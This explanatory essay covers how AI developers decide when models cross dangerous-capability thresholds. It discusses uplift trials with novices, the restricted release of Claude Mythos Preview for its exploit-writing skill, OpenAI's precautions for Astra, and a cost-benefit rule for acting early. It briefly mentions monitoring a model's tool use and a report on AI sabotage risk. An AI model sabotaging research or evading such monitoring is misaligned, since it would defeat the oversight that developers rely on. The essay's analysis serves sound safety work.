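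The thresholds for AI research come closer. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and seems likely to accelerate further, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. A doubling caused by hiring more people would not count. The outcome must come about because of the models, but Anthropic does not require them to think like researchers.

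There is still a good argument for considering achievement. Testers can't observe the harm itself, so they have to predict it from what a model does on other tasks, and a model that passed by using a general ability will probably keep succeeding when the task changes. A model that remembers how to exploit one version of one program is dangerous to anyone still running that version, while a model that worked out the method may be dangerous to everybody. Achievement is therefore evidence about what future users could do with the model, though a pass doesn't have to be an achievement to count towards the threshold.

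### A trial with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give people the model and see what they can do. OpenAI lists laboratory studies among its deeper checks. In a hypothetical trial, the organisers recruit 200 people with a basic science education and randomly assign half to use a model and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Everybody attempts the same harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills to the dangerous ones, and assessors who don't know who had the model judge the results.

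Suppose that 12 of 100 people with the model finish, and 6 of 100 without it. The success rate in this sample is twice as high with the model, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +14 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference or a very large one. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from 3.5 to 8.5 points, which would show that the model helps, but few organisations could afford to supervise 2,000 novices in a laboratory.

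Such a trial avoids several problems with written tests. It doesn't matter whether the model's advice came from memory or reasoning. Correct advice doesn't count if it is too hard to follow, nor does a right answer to a question that no novice would think to ask. People can also make up for a model's weaknesses, for example by noticing that two of its instructions conflict. A model's score when tested alone may therefore greatly understate or overstate how much it helps people.

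The trial is still a substitute for a real attack. Volunteers may be less determined than an attacker, and they have a few weeks, whereas an attacker might have years. The average can also hide large gains by a few participants. If the model did nothing for 95 participants but turned the other five into competent technicians, a developer should worry about those five.

It is also hard to infer success on a whole project from success on single tasks. Suppose a project has five independent stages and the model doubles a novice's chance at each, from 10% to 20%. The chance of completing all five rises 32-fold, from 0.001% to 0.032%, but only about one attempt in 3,000 would succeed. Whether this crosses a threshold depends on how many people would try and how many would suffer if one succeeded. A developer has to decide this before the trial begins, or it will be tempted to choose whichever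 figure suits the result.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Developers usually have to act before they have evidence as good as a large trial. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, citing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations could use the model to secure their own software, with up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold specifically for hacking, so a developer can evidently find an ability alarming without having set a threshold for it.

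Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

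Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview could often write an exploit that lets an attacker run any code, which earlier models could rarely do.

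The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But the organisations were also spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

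If Anthropic's claim was that Mythos Preview had made a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, the public evidence supports only the leap in exploitation. But if earlier models were already good at finding flaws, as Epoch AI thinks, better exploitation alone could make attacks much more likely to succeed. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, so the chance of success is roughly the product of the two chances. Suppose earlier models found a usable flaw 80% of the time and could exploit it 5% of the time, for an overall success rate of 4%. Raising only the exploitation rate to 60% would raise the overall rate to 48%.

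Exploits also make success easy to recognise. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised relatively few false alarms partly because it could check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. Someone running hundreds of cheap attempts would benefit from the same check. On balance, what attackers could have done seems to justify the restriction, even though the evidence for one of the two skills was unclear. The restriction mainly gave people time to repair software, though perhaps not much, since on the earlier trend other models would reach the same level in about seven months.

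### Acting before the proof

OpenAI went further with Astra, which it was still developing in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. It tightened security, began monitoring the model's use of tools and paused any internal work that did not meet the new standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after more tests, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold.

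The alarm turned out to be right, and waiting for proof would have left the model under weaker safeguards for more than three weeks. The general argument for acting early is that leaving a dangerous model unprotected may have irreversible consequences, while safeguards added to a harmless model waste money and time but can be removed later.

But the precautions take considerable money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company was also responding to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Monitoring required additional computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used by the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber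 tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses. A false alarm about a model's hacking ability can therefore make people less safe, because defenders lose a tool and attackers may get a similar one elsewhere.

Anthropic makes a related argument that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead, though it says it may also pause in others. The argument has some force, but any developer could use it to excuse almost anything, and Anthropic profits from continuing.

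A simple calculation helps to show what the disagreement is about. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *r* the chance that it would then lead to a disaster that the safeguards would have prevented, *H* the cost of the disaster and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Acting is worthwhile if

*q* × *r* × *H* > *C*

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If *H* is $200 billion, *r* is 1% and *C* is $100 million, a developer should act once the probability that the model has the ability exceeds 5%. If *r* is 0.1%, it should wait until the probability exceeds 50%. People who agree about a model's test results can therefore disagree about what to do, because they have different estimates of how often the ability would lead to disaster, and testing the model alone can't settle which estimate is right.

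A rule that requires action whenever a developer can't rule out an ability also becomes less selective as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment had become more subjective than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. That was sensible given the doubt, since writing a report is far less disruptive than stopping work.

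Developers can match other measures to the strength of the evidence in the same way. They might respond to a few suspicious passes with closer monitoring and a second round of tests, and pause only if the successes survive both. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download calls for the most caution because the developer can't recall the copies, whereas it can lift a restriction in a day.
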